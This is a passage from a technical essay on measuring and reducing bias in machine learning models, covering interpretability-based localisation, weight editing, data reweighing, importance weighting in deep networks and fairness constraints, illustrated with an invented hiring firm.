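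Testing every connection separately would take too long. Prama and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, so patching each one for their 660 prompts would take about 21 million runs. They instead use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a connection as

|gradient of the bias measure × (activation on the original input − activation on the altered input)|.

The gradient shows how the bias measure responds to a very small change, so the estimate can be wrong when the two activations are far apart.

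Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Researchers can set a feature to zero and observe how the model's answers change.

### The same architecture with different biased weights

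Savani and colleagues give reason to doubt that bias always settles in the same part of a given architecture, which would let developers locate it once and reuse the result. They trained a network with ten layers of 32 units from ten random starting points. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points. The true-positive gap between age groups averaged −0.9 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the random seed could decide which group the network favoured. On COMPAS, where the racial gap averaged 19 points, the standard deviations were 2.7 points for the gap and 0.6 for accuracy.

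Savani and colleagues also estimated how much each weight contributed to the bias, and found that this depended on the seed. Knowing which weights matter in one network therefore does not identify them in another with the same architecture and training data.

The networks may still work in similar ways. Two units in the same layer can swap places, together with their connections, without changing the network's predictions, so separately trained networks could perform the same calculation in different positions. Different positions therefore do not prove that the mechanisms differ, although a list of positions from one network would still be useless for editing another.

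Fine-tuning is a better test, because the network's units stay in place while their weights change. Prama and colleagues used it to study "us versus them" bias, which they define as more positive text about "we" than about "they". Each prompt names one of 165 identities and ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "We are so". They measured bias as the total probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones. For each model, they ranked the connections by estimated effect, separately for "we" and "they" prompts, and kept the top 300.

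Prama and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare's complete works, which are unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top connections for "we" and 88% for "they". GPT-2 Large kept only 10% for "they", Llama-2 kept 2% for "we", and Llama-3 kept about half for each. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus make an earlier map of the bias almost useless. The pattern across models is less certain because the study used only four models and two kinds of fine-tuning, and Prama and colleagues call for tests with more training seeds.

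The other kind of fine-tuning aimed to remove the bias. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top connections afterwards, which suggests that a network can change how strongly it favours one group while using much the same pathways. Llama-3 kept none of its top connections for "we" prompts but 84% of those in a combined ranking of "we" and "they" prompts. This difference suggests that the rankings depend heavily on the prompts used to produce them.

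### How much of the bias is in the located parts?

Prama and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a small set of connections accounts for most of the bias. When they kept only the top 30 connections, the bias measure differed from the full model's by 61% for "we" prompts in GPT-2 Small, and by 86% in GPT-2 Large. If the measure was lower in the reduced networks, they reproduced between 14% and 39% of it. That is a lot for 30 connections out of tens or hundreds of thousands, but it leaves most of the measure unexplained.

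The paper also reports that removing the top 5% of connections eliminates at least 90% of the attribution score in GPT-2 Small. The connections were ranked by this same score, so it should fall quickly when the highest-ranked ones are removed. Directly patching the top 5% reduced the bias measure by only 5.7%.

The measure is open to question because it is slightly higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts in all four models (for example, 0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small), which is the opposite of the expected bias. The expected bias does appear in longer, 30-token continuations, where text about "we" was more positive in every model. The connections that affect the next word may therefore not be the ones that produce the bias in longer text.

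### Separating bias from useful knowledge

A developer would want to remove a located bias without damaging the rest of the model. Prama and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 1% of connections with those from an altered prompt, then did the same for an equal number of random connections. The table shows the percentage reductions in the bias measure and in scores on two general tests: CoLA, which measures how well a model recognises grammatical sentences, and HellaSwag, which measures how well it chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage.

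| Model | Connections patched | Bias | CoLA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top-ranked | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | Random | 1.6% | 13.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | Top-ranked | 14.8% | 12.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | 5.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | Top-ranked | 26.4% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | Random | 6.3% | 16.4% | 65.6% |

Prama and colleagues take the damage as evidence that bias and general language ability are entangled. But patching random connections did about as much damage, so the results mainly show that this kind of patching is harmful wherever it is done. The top-ranked connections have a larger effect on bias than random ones, which is good evidence that the ranking identifies connections relevant to bias. The test is too destructive to show whether a gentler edit could separate the bias from other abilities.

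Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used sparse autoencoders to make a more selective edit. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to 400 names, for which they had reference answers, and to 41 professions, for which any imbalance suggests a stereotype. They also asked it what level of education each profession requires. In each layer, they removed either the 100 features with the largest estimated effect on the answer or the 100 that correlated most strongly with the group.

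For each profession, they measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is a reference share. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and official American employment statistics for education. A score of zero means that the answers match the reference.

| Features removed | Name accuracy | Profession bias |
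|---|---|---|
| Race, largest effect | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 |
| Race, strongest correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 |
| Race, on both lists | 94.9% → 95.1% | 0.910 → 1.784 |
| Gender, largest effect | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 |
| Education, largest effect | – | 1.692 → 2.969 |
| Education, strongest correlation | – | 1.692 → 1.172 |

The race result in the first row best supports separability, since bias fell by about a third while name accuracy fell by two points. Other choices of features made the racial bias worse, in one case nearly doubling it. Evidently, the features that reveal a person's group are not always the ones that produce the stereotype.

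Shan and Mueller describe the gender result as the best balance between reducing bias and keeping accuracy, but each profession appeared only eight times, so the result depends on very few answers. If the model goes from giving all eight supervisors the same gender to giving one of them the other gender, the divergence falls by 0.54 bits. The published drops for supervisors and chief executives are both 0.54, and the drop for cooks, 0.59, fits one changed answer out of seven valid ones. These three drops account for almost all of the average reduction across the 41 professions. The 6% improvement may therefore amount to three changed answers out of 328.

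Stronger evidence comes from a test on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Removing gender features raised accuracy from 70% to 80% on the 240 sentences that contradict an occupational stereotype, and hardly changed it on the rest. But all four ways of choosing features raised accuracy on those 240 sentences to between 78% and 80%, so the careful selection added little. Removing random features would have shown whether the selection added anything.

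Deleting the education features with the largest effect also removed useful knowledge. Before the edit, the model answered that counsellors need a master's degree 75% of the time and a bachelor's degree 25% of the time. Afterwards, it never answered "master's" and answered "bachelor's" 86% of the time. Professions require different levels of education, so an edit that makes the model's answers more uniform can make them less accurate.

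The effects of the edits also depended on the wording of the task. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession instead of after it, every method of removing race features lowered name accuracy and increased racial bias. Many of the most influential features responded to dates, numbers, technical terms or computer code. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, and competence as a proxy for group. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model follow the prompt's rigid format, which would explain why reversing the order changed the results.

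### Across model families

The broad location of bias is more consistent across models than the exact components. In Prama and colleagues' study, the important connections peaked around layers 8 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 25 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2. In Llama-3 they were more spread out, with another concentration near the end. A developer could reasonably start searching in the middle and later layers, but would still need to identify the components separately in each model.

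Compression can also change how widely bias spreads within a model. Kabir and colleagues cite earlier work which found that bias was more evenly distributed in DistilBERT, a compressed model trained to imitate BERT, than in BERT itself. Removing a few components to reduce bias might therefore work less well on DistilBERT.

Shan and Mueller could not test their edits on another model family because the available autoencoders for Llama models gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, removing gender features reduced bias by about 24%, but removing race features reduced it by only 3% or 4%, compared with as much as 34% in the 9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was also much less accurate at recognising race from names (62%), which makes its race results harder to interpret.

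### Editing a trained model

Developers can edit a trained model without first locating its bias. Savani and colleagues compared several ways of searching for weights that give the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases) while keeping a chosen bias measure below 0.05. They tried random changes to all the weights, optimising one layer at a time, and adversarial fine-tuning, in which a second network learns to estimate the bias in a batch of cases. This estimate provides a gradient, so ordinary training steps can reduce the first network's bias.

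These methods start from the network that needs correcting, so the bias doesn't have to be in the same place under every seed. Their results can still depend on the seed. Savani and colleagues tested the methods on three copies of an image network that classified celebrities by whether they looked young. Layer-by-layer optimisation gave balanced accuracies of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.75, while adversarial fine-tuning gave between 0.91 and 0.92.

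The unedited networks had scored 0.82 or 0.83, so adversarial fine-tuning apparently improved accuracy as well as targeting bias. Part of the gain may have come from further training. The original networks had learned the task with all convolutional layers frozen, and the edit may have given them more freedom to adapt. A fair comparison would give the unedited networks the same extra training without the bias penalty.

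Savani and colleagues conclude that editing weights works much better than post-processing when developers adapt a pretrained model. They acknowledge that the editing methods could optimise the exact target used in the comparison, while the post-processing methods were designed for particular fairness measures. They also found it hard to keep bias below the limit on new cases from the tabular datasets, which had too few rows. A search over thousands of weights can easily find a change that suits the validation set by chance.

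Locating the bias first could narrow that search. Some methods also prune the neurons they identify. Kabir and colleagues mention BiasWipe, which selects neurons by their Shapley values, a way of dividing responsibility for an outcome among components that act together. Pruning a neuron is riskier than switching off a feature for a particular task, because it removes the neuron for every other task as well.

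A developer needs to compare any such edit with random edits of the same size, and to test it on differently worded prompts and on tasks where using group information is legitimate. The edit applies only to the version of the model that the developer examined. If the invented firm edited a language model used to screen applications and the supplier later fine-tuned it, the firm would have to measure the bias again and probably repeat the search for the responsible weights. Retraining on corrected data makes that search unnecessary but requires access to the training process.

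## Data-level correction and the model that receives it

A developer who can retrain a model can correct its data first. Kamiran and Calders describe several ways to do so. One of them, reweighing, gives each training case the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label),

where P(group, label) is the share of cases with that combination of group and label. The numerator is the share the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, so combinations that are rarer than this get a weight above 1.

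At the invented firm, the weights are 0.73 for hired A applicants, 1.4 for rejected A applicants, 2.2 for hired B applicants and 0.7 for rejected B applicants. They bring the weighted hiring rate to 44% in both groups. Among the B applicants who passed the test, the 80 hires now count as 176 people and the 160 rejections as 112, so the hired share rises from 33% to 61%. The tree of depth two, which used to reject all of these applicants, now hires them. The tree of depth one already made no use of group and needed no correction.

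Resampling reaches similar proportions by dropping some cases and duplicating others, so it suits learners that do not accept weights. Subsampling only drops cases. To balance the firm's record completely, it would keep 80 people from each of the four combinations, or 320 of the 1,000.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, uses a ranking model to pick the rejected B applicants who came closest to being hired and the hired A applicants who came closest to rejection, then flips their labels. The firm would have to change 96 labels in each group to equalise the hiring rates. Feature repair alters the features, not the labels, until they no longer predict the group. Since 60% of each group passed the test, the firm would only have to delete the group column.

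| Correction | Hired share among A passers | Hired share among B passers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% |
| Reweighing | 100% | 61% |
| Subsampling (on average) | 100% | 67% |
| Relabelling | 73% | 73% |
| Deleting the group column | 73% | 73% |

With any of these corrections, the deeper tree hires everyone who passed, because every share in its branches is above one-half. But a firm with fewer places than qualified applicants would rank people by score, and after reweighing or subsampling, the tree would still score every qualified A applicant above every qualified B applicant. Relabelling removes that difference but introduces 96 false rejections in group A.

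### Wrong labels and missing people

Favier and colleagues argue that reweighing assumes a particular kind of selection bias, in which people with certain combinations of group and label are missing from the data. If so, reweighing should not repair wrong labels. But Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting can recover the best rule under label bias.

The hiring example suggests how both can be right. Reweighing corrects the deeper tree's decisions but not its scores, and only if the bias is not too strong. If the firm had hired just 10 of the 240 qualified B applicants, Kamiran and Calders' weights would leave the weighted share of hires slightly below one-half, and the tree would still reject all 240. With 11 hires, the tree would accept everyone who passed, but each of the 11 hires would have a weight of 13.5.

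Blum and Stangl use a different weight. They multiply group B's positive cases by a factor Z chosen so that

positives in A / negatives in A = Z × positives in B / negatives in B.

For the firm's actual record, Z is 6, which raises the hired share among B passers to 75%. Even with only 10 hires, the share would be 72%. The formula assumes that the two groups have the same true ratio of positives to negatives, and the firm could not learn whether they do from its own record. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also corrects for label bias by reweighting, and assumes that the person who assigned the labels was biased but otherwise trying to be accurate.

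In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested these methods on student records that they treated as fair because men and women passed at nearly equal rates. They added one kind of bias at a time to the training data and tested on the unaltered records. For label bias, they lowered men's marks before applying the pass mark. For "self-selection", they removed men with low marks more often than men with high ones. For "malicious selection", they removed men who had passed and women who had failed.

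Reweighing brought random forests close to the fair baseline under both kinds of selection bias. Under label bias it mostly helped, but it could reduce accuracy when the bias was strong, as the hiring example would suggest. Relabelling helped under label bias, but under selection bias the labels were already correct, so changing them introduced errors and created large new gaps.

Reweighing succeeded under selection bias partly because it left correct labels unchanged. Legast and colleagues found that when the features predicted the outcome well, selection bias did little harm to uncorrected forests unless the bias was extreme. They also limited the forests to a depth of six and required at least ten cases per leaf, so the forests could not memorise individual labels.

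Deleting the gender column worked well in most of the tests, since gender was nearly unrelated to passing in the original data. It failed when strong label bias affected most of the students, as in one course where men made up 82% of the class. A model trained without gender probably learned the penalty on men's marks as a general rule and applied it to women too. This failure was hidden when the models were tested against the biased labels, because both relabelling and deleting gender then looked accurate.

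The effect of reweighing also varies with the model. *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020) applied seven mitigation methods to 40 models shared online. Among these methods, reweighing ranked 2.1 on average for the ten least biased models and 4.5 for the ten most biased. Reweighing may help less when the bias comes from the model's design, although differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

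### Why weights fade in deep networks

A model that memorises every training label ignores the weights. Weighted training minimises

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ,

where ℓ is the loss on one case and w is its weight. No model can memorise the firm's labels from test result and group alone. But if the data included cover letters, every record would be unique, and a large network could fit all 1,000 labels. Each loss would be close to zero, and multiplying it by 2.2 or 0.7 would make almost no difference.

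Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on real networks. "Importance weighting" means training with weighted cases. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the effect had disappeared for most weights.

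By then, the networks also largely agreed on individual pictures. Networks trained with 17 different weightings gave the same answer for 82% of test pictures on average, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The comparison favors the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting before comparing the weightings. Still, changing the weighting apparently affected the networks' answers no more than changing the seed did.

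A short calculation shows why the effect fades. Take a linear classifier that already puts every training case on the correct side of its boundary. The usual loss on a case is then about e^(−sm), where m is the distance from the boundary and s is the overall size of the model's parameters. With a weight w, the loss becomes

w × e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − ln(w)/s)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the case closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. For a weight of 256, this shift is 5.5 units when s is 1 but only 0.055 when s is 100. Training can always lower the loss further by increasing s, so the shift shrinks towards zero. The boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side, regardless of their weights.

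This also explains which settings preserve the effect. Early stopping ends training while s is still small, and a penalty on large parameters keeps s from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the effect. They found no such benefit from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not limit s. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect in a ResNet, though they could not fully explain why.

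A developer who reweights data for a neural network therefore also sets the strength of the correction through the penalty and the stopping time. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose these settings in a principled way, since the weights don't indicate the right values. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still influence how well a network generalises when training stops after a limited number of steps.

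Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights. Reweighing may therefore still affect a briefly fine-tuned language model. The experiments weighted whole classes, such as cats, rather than social groups.

### Dropping cases instead of weighting them

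Byrd and Lipton found that removing pictures of one animal permanently changed a network's predictions, and that weighting the examples could not undo the change. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, based a correction method on this difference between removing and weighting examples. An overparameterised network has more than enough parameters to fit every training label.

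They trained ResNets of different widths to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where few blond people are men. In the reweighted runs, they gave each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender the same total weight. In the subsampled runs, they discarded pictures until every combination had as few as the rarest one. They measured the error on the combination where each network had the highest error.

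| Network and correction | Training data used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, none | 100% | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Large, reweighted | 100% | – | over 60% |
| Smallest, reweighted | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, subsampled | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Reweighting helped the smallest network, which could not fit all its training labels, but failed in the large ones. Stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted networks, though it raised their average error. With subsampling, larger networks had lower worst-group and average error than smaller ones.

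Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by an inductive bias towards memorising as few cases as possible. In their simulation, 90% of the 3,000 training cases belonged to a majority in which a misleading feature matched the label, and 10% to a minority in which it indicated the wrong label. A second, relevant feature was noisier and would misclassify about 16% of cases in either group. A model that relies on the misleading feature must memorise the 300 minority cases, while one that relies on the relevant feature must memorise about 480, so the model tends to rely on the misleading feature.

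Reweighting does not change either number. Subsampling the majority down to 300 cases leaves 600, of which the relevant feature misclassifies only about 95. Relying on the misleading feature would still require memorising 300 cases, so the model now favours the relevant one. These counts are rough, but Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of the argument for linear models. They also found that greater model size stopped hurting the minority when the groups were balanced or the misleading feature was weak enough.

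Subsampling raised the large network's average error from 4.6% to 11.1%, and keeping 3.4% of the data is feasible only with a very large dataset. A firm that kept the same share of 1,000 applications would have 34 left.

It also does not repair wrong labels. Hair colour in CelebA is mostly a matter of fact, but half of the invented firm's 320 rejections in group B are unjustified, and about half of any random sample of them will be too. Selecting cases by how trustworthy their labels look would address this. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate proxy model to choose suitable training data without altering the final classifier, and reports that this reduces the effects of label bias on several datasets.

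Last-layer retraining needs a smaller amount of balanced data than training a whole network. It keeps the features the network has already learned and refits only the final layer on group-balanced data. Sagawa and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. They expanded the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 with random combinations of its features and trained only a logistic regression on top. When trained on a subsample containing 4.6% of the training cases, this classifier also achieved a low worst-group error.

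Refitting the final layer can work only if the fixed features contain the relevant information. ResNet-18 had learned from a broad range of images, so its features could distinguish birds as well as backgrounds. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks did not use 49 useful features when a simpler one was available. If such a network had never represented those features, refitting its final layer could not recover them.

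### Changing what the model can see

Feature repair aims to make the choice of model irrelevant. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) offers a test for this. A developer trains a model to predict group membership from the other features. If even the best such model does little better than chance, no classifier that uses those features can select one group at less than 80% of the other's rate, the usual American legal threshold. But the guarantee depends on the model used in the test, because a linear model might fail to detect the group in features from which a neural network could easily infer it.

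Text makes repair difficult because it contains many proxies. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, where b ranged from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores using two representations of the same applications.

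The first was a general-purpose embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers, most of which an OpenAI model had computed from the text. The second was a rubric of 396 items that admissions officers consider important, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Language models extracted these items from the applications. The rubric left out gender and other demographic information.

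To measure bias, Isley and colleagues changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and recorded how far the predicted score moved. For a model that predicts the altered scores as well as its features allow, they prove that

bias = baseline bias + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male).

With the embedding, that probability changed by 0.91 on average. The baseline was −0.64, slightly in women's favour, so at b = 2.5 the formula predicts a penalty of about 3.9 points for presenting as a woman. When the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, almost none were women.

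The formula has no term for the type of model, and the type made little difference in the experiments. Ridge regression and LASSO, two linear models that penalize large weights differently, both reproduced the added bias when they used the embedding. Random forests did too, although their bias followed the formula less closely. The bias of all three stayed near zero when they used only the rubric. This is good evidence that the representation can matter more than the model class, though the study did not train a neural network on either representation.

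| Representation | Score for predicting gender (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the full text | 0.996 |
| Embedding after removing signs of gender | 0.813 |
| Rubric | 0.617 |

Even after names, pronouns and similar signs were removed from the input, the embedding still contained plenty of information about gender. Another correction made each number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender, but moderate bias remained, and the students admitted this way had lower original scores than those chosen with the rubric.

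The rubric fitted the altered scores less well than the embedding did, but it predicted the original scores better. A developer who compared the two on the biased scores would therefore wrongly choose the embedding, just as a developer at the invented firm would choose the deeper tree.

The original scores favour the rubric because the researchers developed it from the officers' scoring guide. When the researchers instead used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the outcome, the rubric models still selected students with higher grades than the embedding models did. That test covered only students who had enrolled, and the whole study covers a single programme.

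A rubric also cannot prevent bias against qualities it includes. When Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric models learned to overvalue those subjects. Changing an applicant's apparent gender still did not change the predictions, but as the reward grew, the quality of the admitted class fell, eventually below that of the class admitted by the embedding models.

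### Correcting data for pretrained models

A firm that fine-tunes a language model can correct bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning (upstream mitigation) or in its own fine-tuning data (downstream mitigation). *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in RoBERTa. One task was to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

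Steed and colleagues removed gender associations from a model's word representations before fine-tuning. This reduced bias in the pretrained model but had little effect on the fine-tuned classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Bias in the fine-tuning data predicted the classifier's bias much better than bias in the pretrained model did. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's true-positive rate relative to men's.

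Balancing the fine-tuning data did not help. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed (the correlation between before and after was 0.94). The correlation alone would not rule out a uniform reduction, but they report that the size of the bias was also fairly stable. Balancing the numbers does not change how biographies describe men and women. If female surgeons' biographies mention operations less often, for example, the classifier will still misclassify female surgeons more often than male ones.

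Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and also found that balancing did not help. They then deleted the 75 common words in the biographies that BERT represents most similarly to "he" or "she". Fine-tuning on the edited text reduced the bias in every occupation. This supports the idea that proxies in the text cause much of the bias, although deleting 75 other common words would have been a useful comparison.

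For toxic comments, the effect of the same correction depended on whether the model was pretrained. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity groups. This eliminated the original pattern of bias in a RoBERTa model trained from random weights but not in the pretrained one, which classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The pretrained model had apparently learned that association from other text. Skipping pretraining is an unattractive solution because it lowered accuracy on this task from 94% to 67% even before any comments were removed.

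Some upstream corrections do survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a language model on one task with an added objective that reduces bias. It then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a new task without further correction. The reduction in bias carried over. This result may differ from that of Steed and colleagues because this method trained the whole network, whereas they edited only the model's word representations.

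These three studies all began their upstream corrections with a finished pretrained model and left the pretraining text unchanged. They therefore do not show whether filtering or balancing that text would produce a fairer classifier after fine-tuning.

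## In-processing and the choice of architecture

A developer who controls training can leave the data unchanged and instead change the learner or what it optimises. The methods differ in what they need from the learner. Penalties and adversaries need gradients, so they suit neural networks but not a single decision tree, whose yes-or-no splits have none. Boosted trees can use them despite having the same kind of splits, because boosting follows a gradient in each person's score. The reductions method needs only a learner that accepts weighted cases.

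### Penalties and adversaries

A penalty adds a measure of the gap between groups to the training loss. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested several versions on image networks. The simplest minimises

average loss + α × |average loss in group A − average loss in group B|,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. It compares losses because they change smoothly with the network's weights. A small change in a weight usually leaves every yes-or-no decision as it was, so a penalty on decisions would give gradient descent no direction to follow.

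An adversary is a second network trained to predict each person's group from the first network's internal representation. In one common design, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the first network, so training removes the information the adversary was using. If this succeeds completely, any decision rule based on the representation will give both groups favourable decisions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. As Cherepanova and colleagues point out, if the groups' recorded outcomes differ, their false-positive and false-negative rates must then differ too, unless the model's predictions are useless.

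### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat the learner as a closed box and train it repeatedly on the same people with different costs. At first, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. To enforce demographic parity, the method adds a surcharge for selecting anyone from the over-selected group and gives a discount for the other. The two balance across the population, so at the invented firm a discount of δ for group B goes with a surcharge of 2δ/3 for the larger group A. The algorithm works as follows:

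1. Train the learner without any adjustment. At the firm, this produces the tree of depth two, which hires 60% of A and nobody in B.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate, here 36%. Group A is 24 points above it and group B is 36 points below.
3. Raise the surcharge and the discount. They grow with the size of the violations and with the number of rounds they have lasted.
4. Turn the costs into a weighted training set and train again. Each person's label becomes the cheaper decision, and the weight is the difference between the two costs.
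5. Repeat until neither new costs nor a new model could improve the average result by more than a preset amount. Then keep all the trained models and pick one at random for each decision.

With a discount of 0.5, each hired B applicant has a weight of 1.5 and each rejected one a weight of 0.5. Among the B applicants who passed the test, the 80 hires now count as 120 and the 160 rejections as 80, so the tree hires everyone who passed. Any discount between one-third and 1 has this effect. With a discount above 1, hiring a rejected B applicant gives a lower loss than rejecting one, so the labels flip and the tree also hires B applicants who failed.

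Kamiran and Calders' reweighing sets the weights in advance, whereas this method adjusts them until the model's decisions meet the constraint. With only 10 hires among the qualified B applicants, reweighing could not correct the tree, but a discount between 0.92 and 1 would still work.

The random choice in the last step has a drawback. If three early rounds produced the discriminatory tree and the next 97 the fair one, the gap would be only 1.8 points, but each qualified B applicant would have a 3% chance of facing a tree that rejects them all. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search that returns a single model instead. With two groups and demographic parity, it searches over only one number. With four groups it would have to search over three, or six for equalised odds, which they consider too much computation.

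They prove that the mixture's error on new cases is close to the lowest that the constraint allows. The gap shrinks with more data and grows with the capacity of the model class. In their tests with logistic regression and boosted trees, the method reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy on every dataset except the Dutch census data, one of four. The guarantee provides no useful bound for a network that can fit any set of labels. Such a network may also stop responding to the weights, as Byrd and Lipton found, although it would still follow flipped labels.

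### Constraints as a correction for biased labels

A constraint normally lowers accuracy on the training labels, because it excludes the rule that fits them best. When the labels are biased, fitting them less closely can be an improvement. For each constraint, the table shows the most accurate rule it allows, measured against the firm's record.

| Constraint, measured on the firm's record | Best rule allowed | Accuracy on the record | Accuracy on true qualification |
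|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hire those who passed in A, nobody in B | 92% | 76% |
| Zero selection-rate gap | Hire everyone who passed | 84% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Hire everyone who passed | 84% | 100% |
| Equalised odds | Hire everyone who passed, and half of those who failed in A | 72% | 88% |

Equalised odds backfires because hiring everyone who passed gives group B a false-positive rate of 50% according to the record, and matching that rate in group A requires hiring 120 people who failed.

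Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it compares acceptance rates only among recorded hires. If the firm turned down qualified B applicants at random, the 80 it hired are a representative sample of all 240. Accepting recorded hires at the same rate in both groups then means accepting qualified people at the same rate.

Blum and Stangl prove that an equal-opportunity constraint recovers the correct rule under these assumptions:

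- The best rule for each group accepts the same share of people and has the same error rate, η, with errors equally likely for everyone. The two groups therefore have the same true rate of positives.
- Only group B's data are biased. A true positive stays in the data with probability β₊ and a true negative with probability β₋. Each remaining positive gets a negative label with probability v, whatever the person's features.
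- The developer has unlimited data, can use or infer group membership, and can find the most accurate rule that meets the constraint.

If group B makes up a share r of the population, two inequalities must also hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2v) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2v)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone fits the biased labels better than the correct rule does, and if the second fails, accepting everyone fits them better. At the firm, where the test is perfect and nobody is missing, the second condition always holds and the first reduces to v < 1/(2r). Since r is 0.4, the first holds for any mislabelling rate below 100%. If group B made up 80% of applicants, the limit would be 0.625. The firm's actual rate of two-thirds would exceed that, so the constrained learner would reject everyone in both groups.

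The assumption that mislabelling does not depend on a person's features matters most in practice. If the test gave a score and the firm had hired only the highest-scoring B applicants, a rule with a higher cutoff for group B would accept every recorded hire in both groups. That rule would satisfy equal opportunity perfectly while reproducing the discrimination.

Blum and Stangl also show that the constraint can work where their reweighting fails. Suppose group B has 240 people, 60 of them qualified, and the data omit two-thirds of the 180 unqualified people and mislabel half of the qualified ones. The data then contain 30 positives among 120 people. This 25% rate matches the true share, so weights based on overall rates change nothing. But because half of the qualified people are labeled negative, accepting them gives no lower training error than rejecting them.

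They conclude that demographic parity is inadequate, but in their worked example people are missing from the data rather than mislabelled. When half of B's positives are missing, the correct rule selects a smaller share of the remaining B applicants, so it violates demographic parity. If people are only mislabelled, as at the firm, the correct rule still selects equal shares and satisfies the constraint. Demographic parity is therefore a reasonable choice against pure label bias when the groups are equally qualified.

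### Constraints on boosted trees

The reductions method works with boosted trees, but it has to train many models, and its randomised version returns yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. A bank that may block at most 5% of honest customers needs scores to set its cut-off. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts the fairness constraint inside the boosting process.

Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to the direction in which every person's score should move to reduce the loss. FairGBM adds a second push from the constraint. Under equal opportunity, it finds the group whose positive cases have the higher loss and pushes their scores up, while pushing down those of positive cases in the other group. A missed positive counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, which gives no useful gradient, so for a positive case with score f the method uses the smooth substitute log(1 + e^(−f)).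 The strength of the push, λ, depends on the real gap in decisions. After each tree,

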